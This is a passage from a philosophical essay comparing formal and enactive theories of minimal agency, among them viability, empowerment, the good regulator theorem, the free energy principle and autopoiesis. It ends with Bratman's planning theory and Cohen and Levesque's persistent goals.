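Both versions need a viability function, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede the scientist supplies it. They argue this is less arbitrary than supplying a goal, because the same function applies to any physical system and a system must usually exist to achieve anything else. They also hope the function can be derived from the system's dynamics, which is roughly what Beer and colleagues later did for the glider.

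### Choices that affect survival

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, ask instead how much a system's survival depends on how it acts. Their viability function V(x, E) measures how far a system in state x and environment E is from irreversible breakdown. If the system follows the policy π for a time T, its expected cumulative viability is

J(π) = E_π [ ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt ],

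where E_π stands for the average over everything that might happen under that policy. They define agency as the sensitivity of this quantity to the policy:

agency = | ∂J / ∂π |.

Take the forager at position 3 with 4 units of energy, and let V be 1 while it is alive and 0 afterwards, so that J is the expected number of steps it survives. It survives the first three steps whether it heads for the food or moves left or right at random. If it heads for the food, it is certain to survive the fourth step too. If it moves at random, it survives the fourth step only if it goes left three times in a row, which has probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8. Over four steps, J is therefore 4 for the forager that heads for the food and 3 + 1/8 = 3.125 for the one that moves at random.

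The size of the gap depends on T. Over three steps there is no gap, so the forager's choices seem not to matter. Over a hundred steps, J is 100 for the first forager and at most about 15 for the second. The gap also depends on where the forager starts. At position 3 with 3 units of energy, it is doomed and every policy gives the same J, so its agency is zero. The forager itself has not changed, so the formula measures an agent's situation as much as the agent.

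Comparing two policies is not quite what the formula requires, since a derivative measures the effect of a small change in one policy. Suppose the forager goes left with probability q at every step and right otherwise. Then J = 3 + q³ over four steps, and the derivative is 3q². This is 3 for a forager that always goes left, 0.75 for one that wanders at random, and 0 for one that always goes right. The last result is misleading. That forager could save its life by changing its policy completely, but a slight change would hardly help. (A policy also has many such probabilities, one for every action in every state, and the formula leaves open how to combine their effects into a single number.)

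A well-adapted organism can have the opposite problem. A bacterium keeps swimming the wrong way if it tumbles too rarely and gets nowhere if it tumbles too often. If J peaks at some rate in between, its derivative with respect to the rate is zero there. By this measure, a bacterium that had evolved to tumble at exactly that rate would have no agency over how often it tumbles. Comparing policies that are far apart, as with the two foragers, avoids both problems, but someone then has to choose which policies to compare.

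A system may also score high without acting to keep itself in existence. A time bomb's survival depends almost entirely on its timer, so the bomb is highly sensitive to its own policy. Scrambling its information about its surroundings would not affect its survival, so it would score zero on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. Regulation requires both detecting and acting, and each measure tests only one of them.

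Solé and colleagues use their definition to explain a gap in a chart of natural and artificial minds. The chart places machines where computing power is high and agency is low. A machine's existence typically does not depend on what it does, and people can copy, pause or restart it. The chart is conceptual and does not plot measurements.

### A kernel and a choice of outcomes

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a preprint with a single author, combines survival with the power to make a difference. For Tsiokos, an agent must have a viability kernel that is not empty, and its actions must be able to change what happens outside it. He measures the second condition by *empowerment*, a quantity that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

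empowerment = max I(A; Y),

where A is the sequence of actions, Y is the outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing A at random. If a system has n actions and each leads to a different, certain outcome, its empowerment is log₂ n bits. In the middle of its line, the forager can end a step in three different positions, so it has 1.58 bits. At either end it has 1 bit. It has as much empowerment when it is doomed at position 3 as when it is safe there, which is why Tsiokos needs the kernel too.

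A third condition is meant to ensure that the agent is a stable object. It uses coarse descriptions of the system, which leave out some details. A rule maps each description to the most likely description a little later. A description fails if applying the rule twice gives a different result from applying it once. The *defect* is the proportion of descriptions that fail, and it should be low for an agent.

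Tsiokos tested the definition on a simulated system that moves around a ring. The system has a budget, and random noise can damage it. It can step left, step right or use some of its budget for a repair. The length of a step depends on a two-phase clock, so stepping left then right can end somewhere different from stepping right then left. Tsiokos then removed or weakened one feature at a time. The table gives the median empowerment over the states in the kernel, for sequences of two actions.

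| Version | States in the kernel | Empowerment (bits) | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| Clock has no effect on steps | 64 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| More noise | 64 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Repair sometimes fails | 64 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Actions cost nothing | 64 | 0.79 | 1 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without repair, the viability kernel is empty and the agent disappears, so Tsiokos concludes that an agent must maintain itself to exist. The clock affects only empowerment, and only when the system can combine two actions. With single actions, empowerment is 1.05 bits whether or not the clock matters.

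The result for repair is less informative than it looks. Tsiokos uses a worst-case kernel, which allows for every possible outcome, however improbable. In a further experiment, he treated damage as unsafe and varied the noise and the price of repair. He acknowledges that any damage the system cannot rule out then empties the kernel. But in the runs behind the table, a state was safe as long as the budget was at least 1, damaged or not, and Tsiokos does not explain how the loss of repair emptied the kernel under that rule. The defect is also puzzling. In the table it is 0 without repair, which should mean perfect stability, but in a separate experiment it was 1 without repair and 0 with it.

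His controls are more useful. In one, a system with only one available action has zero empowerment, however much it moves. In another, an external timetable determines what happens and the system's actions have no effect, so its empowerment is also zero. But a modeller who mistakes the timetable for the system's own choice will calculate 1 bit. Anyone who measures agency this way must first establish which variables the system controls.

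Even with these precautions, the thermostat meets both main conditions. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and a modeller defines 19 to 21 °C as the "safe" range for the room. From any temperature in that range, switching the heater on or off as needed keeps the room within it, so the kernel is the whole range. The two settings lead to two different temperatures, so the empowerment is 1 bit. The thermostat passes because the modeller chose the limits and applied them to the room, and the formulas do not distinguish extrinsic limits like these from intrinsic ones.

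### Does a regulator need a model?

If these measures count the thermostat as an agent, one remedy is to also require something inside the system, such as the model of the world that Adlam and her co-authors require. Ashby thought that good regulation already implied such a model. In 1970 he and Roger Conant published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", whose result is known as the *good regulator theorem*.

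Imagine weather that is cold, mild or hot, and a regulator that can heat a room, do nothing or cool it. The room is comfortable only if the regulator heats it in the cold, leaves it alone in mild weather and cools it in the heat. The best regulator's responses then follow the weather exactly, and from a record of them you could reconstruct the weather. Conant and Ashby proved a general version of this. They counted a regulator as good if it made the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, and showed that the simplest of the best regulators responds according to

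R = h(S),

where S is the state of the regulated system, R is the response and h is a function that gives exactly one response for each state. "Model" here means that the responses mirror the states, possibly with some detail lost.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Suppose the regulator also has a fan, and running it in mild weather works just as well as doing nothing. A regulator that tosses a coin between the two on mild days does its job perfectly, but its response is no longer a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, conclude that the theorem covers only some good regulators, a point that John Baez and John Wentworth had already made in blog posts. The "model" can also be trivial. Where it is always cold, the best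 regulator heats all the time, and this constant response satisfies the theorem. And because low entropy is the only test of success, a regulator that reliably freezes the room counts as good.

Evidence also comes from robots and simulations. In the 1980s Valentino Braitenberg described simple vehicles with light sensors wired straight to their motors. They steer towards or away from a lamp, and nothing in them looks like a model of it. Researchers in artificial life have since evolved many controllers that perform well without any apparent model.

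Virgo and colleagues defend the slogan by redefining "model". They describe an agent by its internal state x, a rule that gives its action in each state, and a rule that updates x after each sensory input. The environment has a state y and responds to the agent's actions. An observer chooses a *good set* G of combinations (x, y) in which things are going well. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R such that a system that starts in R stays in R. R is a viability domain for an agent whose behaviour is already fixed.

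The observer can now attribute beliefs to the agent:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R }.

When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). Virgo and colleagues prove that, once in R, the system stays there if and only if these beliefs update consistently. Beliefs update consistently if, after each action and input, the new beliefs include every environmental state that the old beliefs, the action and the input leave possible. The observer can also interpret the agent as wanting the environment to be in one of the states that G pairs with x. They also prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as always believing that its goal is met, with beliefs that update consistently and are not contradictory in at least one state.

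The forager shows how little this requires. Take one that always walks left towards the food and stays there, with nothing inside it that keeps track of its position. Let x be its energy and y its position, and let G contain every combination in which it is alive. Its largest possible R is then the nine-state kernel, and each row of the kernel table gives one belief. The forager "believes" that it is at most three steps from the food when it has 4 units of energy, at most two steps when it has 3, and at most one when it has 2. This belief updates as the forager moves. If it has 3 units and takes a step without finding food, it has 2 units left and must now be one step away. The belief can also be false. At position 3 with 3 units, the forager "believes" that it is within two steps of the food, but it dies because the food is farther away.

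Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer could choose a different good set and attribute different beliefs. Even a doorstop has a model by their definition. It has only one state, so it always "believes" the same thing, and they advise against taking that interpretation seriously. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because her internal state changes with what she learns. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to remove only the trivial part of a model.

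Regulation therefore does not require a model in Adlam's sense, which the agent uses to compare possible actions. It does guarantee a model in Virgo's sense, but having one does not distinguish an agent from a doorstop. A useful criterion would have to specify how much the attributed beliefs must change with what the system encounters.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is the most general theory that connects persistence with belief. It applies to anything that remains distinct from its surroundings for some time. Such a thing has internal states and a boundary, which Friston calls a *Markov blanket*. The boundary consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the thing, and active states, through which the thing affects the outside. According to the principle, if the thing persists, its internal states will look as if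 they encode beliefs about the outside, and its internal and active states will change as if to keep a quantity called *variational free energy* low.

Let s be the sensory state, η the state of the outside world, and q(η) the probabilities that the internal states encode for it. Then

F = D( q(η) ‖ p(η | s) ) − log₂ p(s).

D measures how far these beliefs are from the correct ones given s, and is zero if they match. The other term, the *surprise*, is 1 bit for a sensory state with probability 1/2 and 10 bits for one with probability 1/1,024. A system can reduce F by correcting its beliefs or by acting so that its sensory states are less surprising. The probabilities p(s) describe which sensory states a system of this kind is usually in while it persists. For a human, a body temperature of 37 °C is unsurprising and 42 °C is very surprising, so keeping surprise low over time resembles keeping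 Ashby's essential variables within their limits.

*Active inference* extends the principle to planning. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, a paper with Friston among its authors, describe an agent that has beliefs about hidden states and preferences about what it will observe. The preferences take the form of probabilities, so that the agent treats what it wants as what is likely. It then chooses the course of action with the lowest *expected free energy*, which in its usual form is

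G = − (expected log-probability of the observations, given the preferences) − (expected information gain).

One example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent does not know which is which, and once it enters an arm it cannot leave. It can also go down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. If cheese is worth 3 bits to the agent, a shock −3 and the cue nothing, entering either arm is worth 0 on average. Visiting the cue is also worth 0, but it provides 1 bit of information, so the agent goes there first even if it plans only one step ahead. If cheese were worth 5 and a shock only −1, an arm would be worth 2 on average, and the agent would enter one without visiting the cue.

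Wilson and colleagues measure this agent's agency by its empowerment, calculated from its own beliefs. At the start it has 1 bit, because left and right look the same to it. In either arm it has 0 bits, because every action leads to the same observation. After visiting the cue it has 1.58 bits, because it can choose between three distinct outcomes. It is reasonable that finding things out gives the agent more control, but on this measure an agent shut in with the cheese has no agency even though it has everything it prefers.

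Wilson and colleagues count it as a strength that such an agent is always rational given its model. When it behaves oddly, the cause is mistaken beliefs, wrong assumptions or unusual preferences. A critic can object that if any behaviour can be explained by some set of beliefs and preferences, then fitting the description does not show that a system is an agent.

Pendulums and power grids illustrate the objection. Two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam gradually fall into step, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century. They affect each other only through the beam, and so you can describe one pendulum as inferring what the other is doing and acting to reduce its surprise. The same description fits the generators on a power grid, which pull one another into step at 50 or 60 cycles per second, but few people would call either system an agent.

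Defenders usually accept the examples but deny that they are a problem. They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which applies to both thrown stones and planets and isn't meant to distinguish between them. On their view, agents differ from other systems in the kind of model involved. Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and their co-authors made this distinction in 2018, when they described coupled pendulums as engaged in "mere active inference" and reserved "adaptive active inference" for systems whose models extend into the future and cover the consequences of their own actions.

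This answers the objection that the theory counts pendulums as agents, but only the extra condition now separates agents from pendulums. *E. coli* responds to recent changes in sugar concentration, and nothing in it represents what will happen if it tumbles. Read literally, the condition therefore excludes the bacterium as well as the pendulum. If an observer may attribute the model, as in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the bacterium qualifies again, but then defenders must explain why an observer may not attribute such a model to the pendulum.

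## Self-maintenance as the source of an agent's own norms

In most of these theories, someone outside the system sets the standard of success, such as a safe range, a viability function or a good set. Theorists of *enaction*, an approach to the mind that grew out of the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, argue that living things set their own standards. The argument has four steps.

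1. Some systems produce and renew themselves. A bacterium makes its own membrane and enzymes.
2. These systems are *precarious*, which means that their parts and processes decay unless their own activity keeps renewing them.
3. Some states are therefore good or bad for the system itself, because they help or hinder the activity that keeps it in existence.
4. Such a system is an agent when it regulates its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.

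Biologists can check whether a system renews itself and whether it would otherwise decay. Critics mostly dispute the inference from those facts to judgments of "good" and "bad".

### From autopoiesis to adaptivity

In the early 1970s Maturana and Varela coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for what they thought distinguishes living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together to react. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars, not factories. In a computer model that Maturana and Varela published with Ricardo Uribe in 1974, particles on a grid link up into a closed chain around a catalyst. Links break down at random, but the catalyst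 makes new ones, and the chain keeps the new links from drifting away before they can fill the gaps.

At first Maturana and Varela kept purposes out of the theory. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces the change to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela that drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas. Unlike a stone, which lasts if nothing happens to it, a bacterium has to keep doing something to continue existing. Jonas concluded that an organism has a goal of its own, to go on existing.

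Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, accepted much of this but thought that autopoiesis was not enough. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so autopoiesis separates life from death without making any living state better or worse than another. A cell that repaired its membrane at a constant rate and did nothing else would survive some disturbances and not others, but, like the glider, it would act no differently when close to death.

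Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. When an adaptive system is close enough to the boundary of its viability region, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second. This keeps it from reaching the boundary while moving outwards, the condition McShaffrey and Beer later used to define death. At the same low sugar concentration, the repair-only cell would behave the same way whether the concentration was falling or rising, but *E. coli* responds to the direction of change.

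Theorists also have to say what is precarious. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) uses the glider from the Game of Life to distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. These kinds differ in how much of the system is built into the model, since only what is not built in can fall apart. In the standard Game of Life the grid never wears out, so a glider can lose only its pattern. A bacterium also has to replace molecules that break down by themselves, and it needs energy to do so.

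### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition. They complained that existing definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on terms such as "perceiving" and "acting" that are as unclear as "agent". They started from the rough idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm, and drew three conditions from it.

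*Individuality* requires a system to set its own boundary with its surroundings. A living cell does this by continually remaking its membrane and the reactions inside it. A gas in a container fails this condition because only the container keeps it in one place, and a "workplace" made up of a desk, a lamp and a computer fails it because it is a single thing only for the person who uses it as one.

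Barandiaran and colleagues give a regress argument for this condition. An observer who draws a system's boundary must be an individual too. If every observer's boundary had to be drawn by another observer, the explanation would never end, so some individuals must define themselves. That seems right, but it does not follow that every agent defines itself. Someone can accept that an engineer defines herself and a thermostat does not, and still call the thermostat an agent.

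*Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system be an active source of the interaction. A diver who jumps off a cliff meets this condition, but a kitten being warmed by its mother does not, even though it needs the warmth, because the mother controls the interaction.

It is hard to say what being the source amounts to. Some theorists look for the system that supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still acting. Others look for statistical signs that changes in the system precede changes in its surroundings. But a diver and a person who slips off the same cliff fall in almost the same way, and differ only in the moment before. Barandiaran and colleagues instead ask which side changes the terms of the interaction:

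dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the third, the agent's state changes some of those conditions, p, during a limited period T. The diver's muscles take her from a situation in which the ground holds her up to one in which gravity alone can make her fall.

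Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a condition or an ordinary variable. For example, the heater's setting appeared as a variable in the room's equation, but it could equally be described as a condition that the thermostat changes, in which case the thermostat would pass the test.

*Normativity* requires that the interaction be subject to a norm that the system itself generates. A bacterium that steers towards food by a mechanism tied to its metabolism meets this condition. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease does not, because although her body is an individual and the source of the movement, the movement does not respond to anything her body needs. Barandiaran and colleagues add that norms make failure possible, since nothing a planet does counts as failing to follow the law of gravity, whereas a bacterium can fail to find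 food.

They then describe a kind of organisation that is supposed to satisfy all three conditions. Slightly simplified, a system S is an agent in a particular interaction with its environment E if and only if:

- S is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible, and each would run down if it were cut off from the network.
- S depends on certain conditions that in turn depend on E, where E consists of the outside processes that affect S and that S affects.
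- S changes the constraints on the interaction, and these changes help to maintain some of the processes in S.

The bacterium is the clearest case. Its norms come from the ways it could lose its organisation, and its swimming helps prevent that. But the definition does not mention chemistry, so the processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Being alive is therefore enough for agency in suitable conditions, but it may not be necessary.

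The requirement that the changes help maintain the system is too weak. Suppose the person with the tremor is sitting in a cold room, and the shaking happens to keep her warm. Her body produces the movement, and the movement helps maintain her body, so she is acting under the definition. The case resembles that of Davidson's climber, whose hands open as he might have wished but in the wrong way. Di Paolo's adaptivity condition excludes the tremor, because the shaking would continue unchanged if the room became too hot. Shivering meets the condition, because it starts when the body cools and stops when it warms up.

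Mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism raise another difficulty. In a note, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem following a fixed norm of its own is an external constraint on the agent. They leave open what this means for reflexes, such as the widening of the pupil that troubled Frankfurt. *E. coli* raises the same doubt. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use as food. Much of its steering therefore responds to what is outside the cell rather than to how well the cell is feeding itself. If agency requires the whole organism to be involved, *E. coli* is a less clear case of a minimal agent than its use as the standard example suggests.

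### A habit as an individual

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, tested the definition on a system without a metabolism, a simple simulated robot whose sensors and motors are connected to a medium that records how they change together. When the robot is in a situation similar to an earlier one, the medium pushes the motors to repeat what they did then. Each repetition strengthens the record, and records fade if the robot does not revisit them.

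Some patterns of movement sustain themselves under these rules. A pattern that repeatedly brings the robot back to the situations in which it began reinforces its own records. If something interrupts the pattern for long enough, the records fade and it disappears. This is a simple model of a habit, which is precarious in the same sense as a cell, although it consists of behaviour rather than molecules.

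Egbert argues that some of these structures count as autonomous individuals under the 2009 definition, and that they can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their viability. He compares this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial steering, one that depends on metabolism and one that does not. The program sets how fast unused records fade, but not which patterns will last. In that respect, the habit's limits resemble the glider's, which follow from the rules of the game.

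The robot in this model still exists if its habit disappears, and it may form another, so any norms belong to the habit and not to the robot. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, because they expect most natural agents to contain several self-maintaining systems at different scales. But then some of the norms in a person will not obviously be that person's own. For example, a smoking habit's norms would depend on what sustains the habit, which differs from what keeps the smoker alive.

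### Why agency might need anticipation

In *A Matter of Time* (June 2026), López-Díaz and Gershenson proposed a stricter account of agency. They say that Ashby's work and the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues both treat agency as robust goal-directedness, a criterion they consider too permissive because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also settle into stable behaviour. This criticism fits Ashby better than Barandiaran and colleagues, whose individuality condition already excludes the thermostat. More importantly, López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that other theorists often conflate.

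| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | Order that outside constraints sustain, as in a flame |
| Goal-directedness | Favours changes that keep it viable | A goal that a designer assigns, or mere settling into equilibrium |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures | Fixed feedback with variables chosen from outside |
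| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, do or treat as relevant | Adjusting settings within a fixed range of possibilities |

A *constraint* here is something that channels a process while staying relatively unchanged, such as an enzyme that speeds up a reaction. A system is autonomous only if its constraints form a closed loop, in which the processes they channel also produce and repair them. The system still takes in matter and energy from outside. A virus by itself is not autonomous in this sense, because it relies on its host for most of the machinery that copies it.

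An enzyme acts quickly but eventually breaks down, and the cell must have made another by then. Because a cell cannot maintain all its parts at once, what it does now must prepare for what it will need later. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider this a primitive form of anticipation, present in every self-producing organisation. This anticipation becomes agency when the system also uses it to choose how to interact with its surroundings before the relevant change has fully happened. A system that only restores itself after each disturbance may be goal-directed, but it is not yet an agent.

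Bacteria can do something like this. Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2009 that *E. coli*, which meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose in the gut, responds to lactose by partly switching on its genes for digesting maltose. When they grew populations on lactose for hundreds of generations without maltose following, this response weakened. The cell prepares for maltose before it arrives, but natural selection produced this response, and changing it took many generations. López-Díaz and Gershenson require that the arrangement linking sensing to action be revisable and come from within the organisation. If the individual cell has to revise it, this example may not count. If revision by the lineage is enough, the lineage seems to be the agent, rather than the cell.

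They also propose ways to measure their conditions. One is the *semantic closure index*, the weighted share of a system's "interpreters" that it maintains itself. An interpreter is a part that connects a signal to a response. The index is

SCI = Σ W(i) · a(i) · b(i) / Σ W(i),

where W(i) is the importance of interpreter i to the system's viability. The number a(i) is 1 if the system's own processes maintain the interpreter and 0 otherwise, and b(i) is 1 if disturbing it disrupts the link between sensing and control. A thermostat's sensor and switch both matter to its operation, but it maintains neither, so it scores 0. A bacterium that makes all its receptors, signalling proteins and motors scores 1. The result depends on where the researcher draws the boundary, since a thermostat together with the firm that repairs it would score 1 as well. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore ask researchers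 to declare the boundary in advance and check whether the result survives other reasonable choices.

López-Díaz and Gershenson measure anticipation by comparing how well a researcher who knows a system's present surroundings and relevant history can predict its actions with and without also knowing its internal state. This comparison can fail to detect anticipation. If the researcher's record of the history includes the sugar concentrations a bacterium met over the last few seconds, knowing the bacterium's internal memory of them will add little to the prediction, although the bacterium depends on that memory to steer. López-Díaz and Gershenson prefer a stronger test, in which the researcher disrupts the internal state and sees whether the system becomes worse at keeping itself viable. They present these measures as first approximations, not as a finished experimental programme.

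### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame comes close to meeting the 2009 definition. Its heat vaporises wax, the vapour feeds the burning, and the hot gases rise and draw in fresh oxygen. Each process makes another possible, and each would stop without the rest. The rising gases even change the flow of air around the flame in a way that keeps it alight.

López-Díaz and Gershenson would reply that the flame does not produce its own constraints. The wick channels wax to the flame, but the flame burns the wick and cannot make another. A bacterium doesn't make its own sugar, but this doesn't count against it, because sugar is a resource it uses up and not a constraint. The reply is less convincing for a hurricane. Its circulation channels warm, moist air towards the centre, and the heat this air releases sustains the circulation, so the hurricane produces at least one of its own constraints.

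Adaptivity gives a clearer reason to exclude flames and hurricanes, because neither distinguishes dangerous tendencies from harmless ones and acts on the difference. A flame that is short of oxygen burns less strongly and so draws in less air, which worsens the shortage. A hurricane weakens over cool water, and nothing in it acts to return it to warm water.

But this changes the original argument. If self-production and precariousness were enough for norms, warm water would be good for the hurricane, whether or not the hurricane regulated anything. Enactive theorists can accept that hurricanes have norms but are not agents. They can also insist on fuller self-production, but then they must say how much is enough. Or they can say that a state is good or bad for a system only if the system treats it differently from other states. The last option fits Di Paolo's reason for adding adaptivity,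 but it makes regulation part of what creates the norm, rather than just a response to a norm that precariousness has already created.

### From "it persists" to "it ought"

Barandiaran and colleagues say that, because an organism is precarious, there is always something it "ought to do" for the sake of its own existence. David Hume objected to drawing conclusions about what ought to be from premises only about what is. A bacterium needs sugar to survive, just as iron needs damp air to rust. Nobody infers that iron ought to be in damp air, so Barandiaran and colleagues need a reason to treat the bacterium differently.

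One reply is that a bacterium that stops maintaining itself soon ceases to be a bacterium, whereas rust remains rust when it stops spreading. Everything else the bacterium does depends on its survival, so survival is not just one of many outcomes an observer could have picked. Unlike a thermostat's organisation, the bacterium's determines which conditions it needs.

This explains whose standard it is, but not why meeting it is worthwhile. The fact that something needs certain conditions to exist is not a reason for it to exist. The dispute is partly about the word "ought", which can express a reason to do something or merely a standard of success. A chess move can be bad by the standards of chess even if nobody has a reason to play. The enactive argument supports only a standard of success, by which a bacterium succeeds when it finds sugar and fails when it runs out. This gives the bacterium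 a norm of its own, but it does not give the bacterium or anyone else a reason to care whether the norm is met.

### Norms from natural selection

Another explanation of biological norms is the *selected-effects* theory, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s. On this theory, the function of a trait is whatever its earlier instances did that caused natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so pumping is the function.

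A theory that bases norms on what a trait's predecessors did handles some cases more easily than self-maintenance does. On that theory, a stopped heart is still supposed to pump, even though it no longer helps keep the body alive. The theory can also account for acorns, which take a great deal of an oak's energy but do nothing to keep that oak alive. Defenders of the self-maintenance view, including Cristian Saborido, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, reply that the organisation being maintained can extend across generations. But then the norm that acorns serve belongs to something larger than the individual oak.

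The selected-effects theory has the opposite weakness. In a 1987 thought experiment, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. On this theory, the copy's heart would have no function because it has no evolutionary history, yet the copy would die if its heart stopped. Natural selection can also favour what harms an organism. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA that disables sperm without it, and this DNA spreads even though it lowers the mouse's fertility and can kill offspring that inherit two copies.

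If an agent's norms are to be its own, an account of agency must explain what is good or bad for that particular individual now. Self-maintenance explains this better than natural selection does, though natural selection better explains why a trait is there and what it is supposed to do.

### Is avoiding death enough?

Barrett raises a different objection, that even if persistence creates norms, they are purely negative. They require a system to avoid certain states, but they don't favour any of the states in which it is viable. Growth, play and enjoyment seem to involve more than not dying. He adds that, by Di Paolo's own definition, whatever a system does in the region where nothing threatens it apparently doesn't count as behaviour.

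There are two replies to Barrett. First, Barandiaran and colleagues count tensions and imbalances, as well as direct threats, as relevant to an agent's norms, provided that correcting them helps to avert more serious danger later. These corrections can be better or worse by degrees when chance is involved, since one state may give an organism a 99 per cent chance of surviving the winter and another only 90 per cent. Persistence therefore ranks more states than Barrett allows. Second, enactive theorists hold that one organism can contain several self-maintaining systems, such as habits or social identities, each with its own norms, so a violinist may have a reason to practise that is unrelated to keeping her body alive.

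Barrett anticipates the second reply. If each of these systems aims only to preserve itself, adding more of them creates more things to avoid losing but doesn't explain why a violinist would want to improve. Degrees of safety don't help either when two options are equally safe. The forager had no survival-based reason to prefer any one of its 48 safe policies. Similarly, the woman with a thesis to finish will survive the evening whether she works or goes out.

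## Commitments, and what happens when they conflict with survival

The woman stays at her desk in April because of a decision she made in January. Davidson's early theory cannot easily explain this, because it explains an action by a desire and a belief that the person has when she acts. On a warm evening, her desire to go out may well be stronger than her desire to stay, and on this theory the January decision would matter only if it had left her with some desire. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) argues that an intention is a distinct state that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs, and that much of its influence comes long before the time to act.

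An intention of this sort is one form of *commitment*. Another is a norm that someone has accepted, such as a rule against lying. A commitment constrains later deliberation, and the agent does not drop it whenever a slightly better option appears.

### What plans do

In January the woman plans to finish by June but has decided little else, and she does not yet know which chapter she will write in May. Bratman thought that most plans start out partial, and that even a partial plan changes how a person thinks. Because her plan settles whether to finish, she no longer reconsiders it every morning, and a friend can book a trip with her for July. The plan also gives her problems to solve, such as when to write and where to get the last of her data, and it rules out options that conflict with it. She turns down a job abroad that starts in April, without comparing salaries, because she could not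 take it and still finish. Thirty years later, *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2017) described the role of plans in much the same terms.

Plans work this way because of two demands on anyone who has them. *Consistency* requires that she could carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs are true. *Means-end coherence* requires that, if she intends to finish and believes she must collect more data to do so, she either intends to collect it or gives up the plan. Desires are not subject to these demands. She can want to finish by June and also want to go out every evening. She is irrational only if she intends both while knowing she can't do both.

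She also expects to lose touch with some friends this spring, but she doesn't intend to. She doesn't need to work out how to lose touch with them, and if they kept calling, she wouldn't discourage them.

Plans must also be stable. Suppose a student has 150 evenings before her thesis is due in June and needs most of them. Losing any one evening hardly affects her chances, and an evening out is pleasant now. If she decided afresh each time, she could find a good reason to go out every evening and have no thesis in June. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a collection of Bratman's later essays, someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. Deciding which reasons are special enough is a matter of meta-control.

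People seem to behave like this even when little is at stake. Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had people steer a figure on a screen towards either of two equally attractive destinations. When the game knocked the figure off course and made the other destination the better choice, people tended to keep going to the one they had picked, unlike a simulated player that maximised expected utility at every step. People also tended to avoid paths that would have kept both options open. This second tendency looks more like what Bratman described. People might have kept going only because comparing routes again is tiresome, but it is harder to explain in that way why they would give up a flexible path in advance.

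### A goal kept until it is achieved or impossible

The planning theory appealed to computer scientists, who wanted programs that would neither abandon a task at every new input nor pursue it for ever. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specify how firmly an agent holds a goal by stating when it can drop the goal. Their basic notion is the *persistent goal*. In simplified notation, an agent has p as a persistent goal if all of these hold:

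- GOAL(later p): the agent has the goal that p become true.
- BEL(not p): the agent believes that p is not true yet.
- BEFORE(BEL(p) or BEL(never p), not GOAL(later p)): before the agent drops the goal, it comes to believe either that p is true or that p never will be.

An agent intends to do something if it has the persistent goal of believing that it is about to do it and then immediately doing it. The belief requirement excludes some flukes like that of Davidson's climber. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man has decided to kill his uncle, and the thought makes him drive so nervously that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He has killed his uncle, as he wanted to, but he didn't believe he was about to do it, so his intention is not fulfilled.

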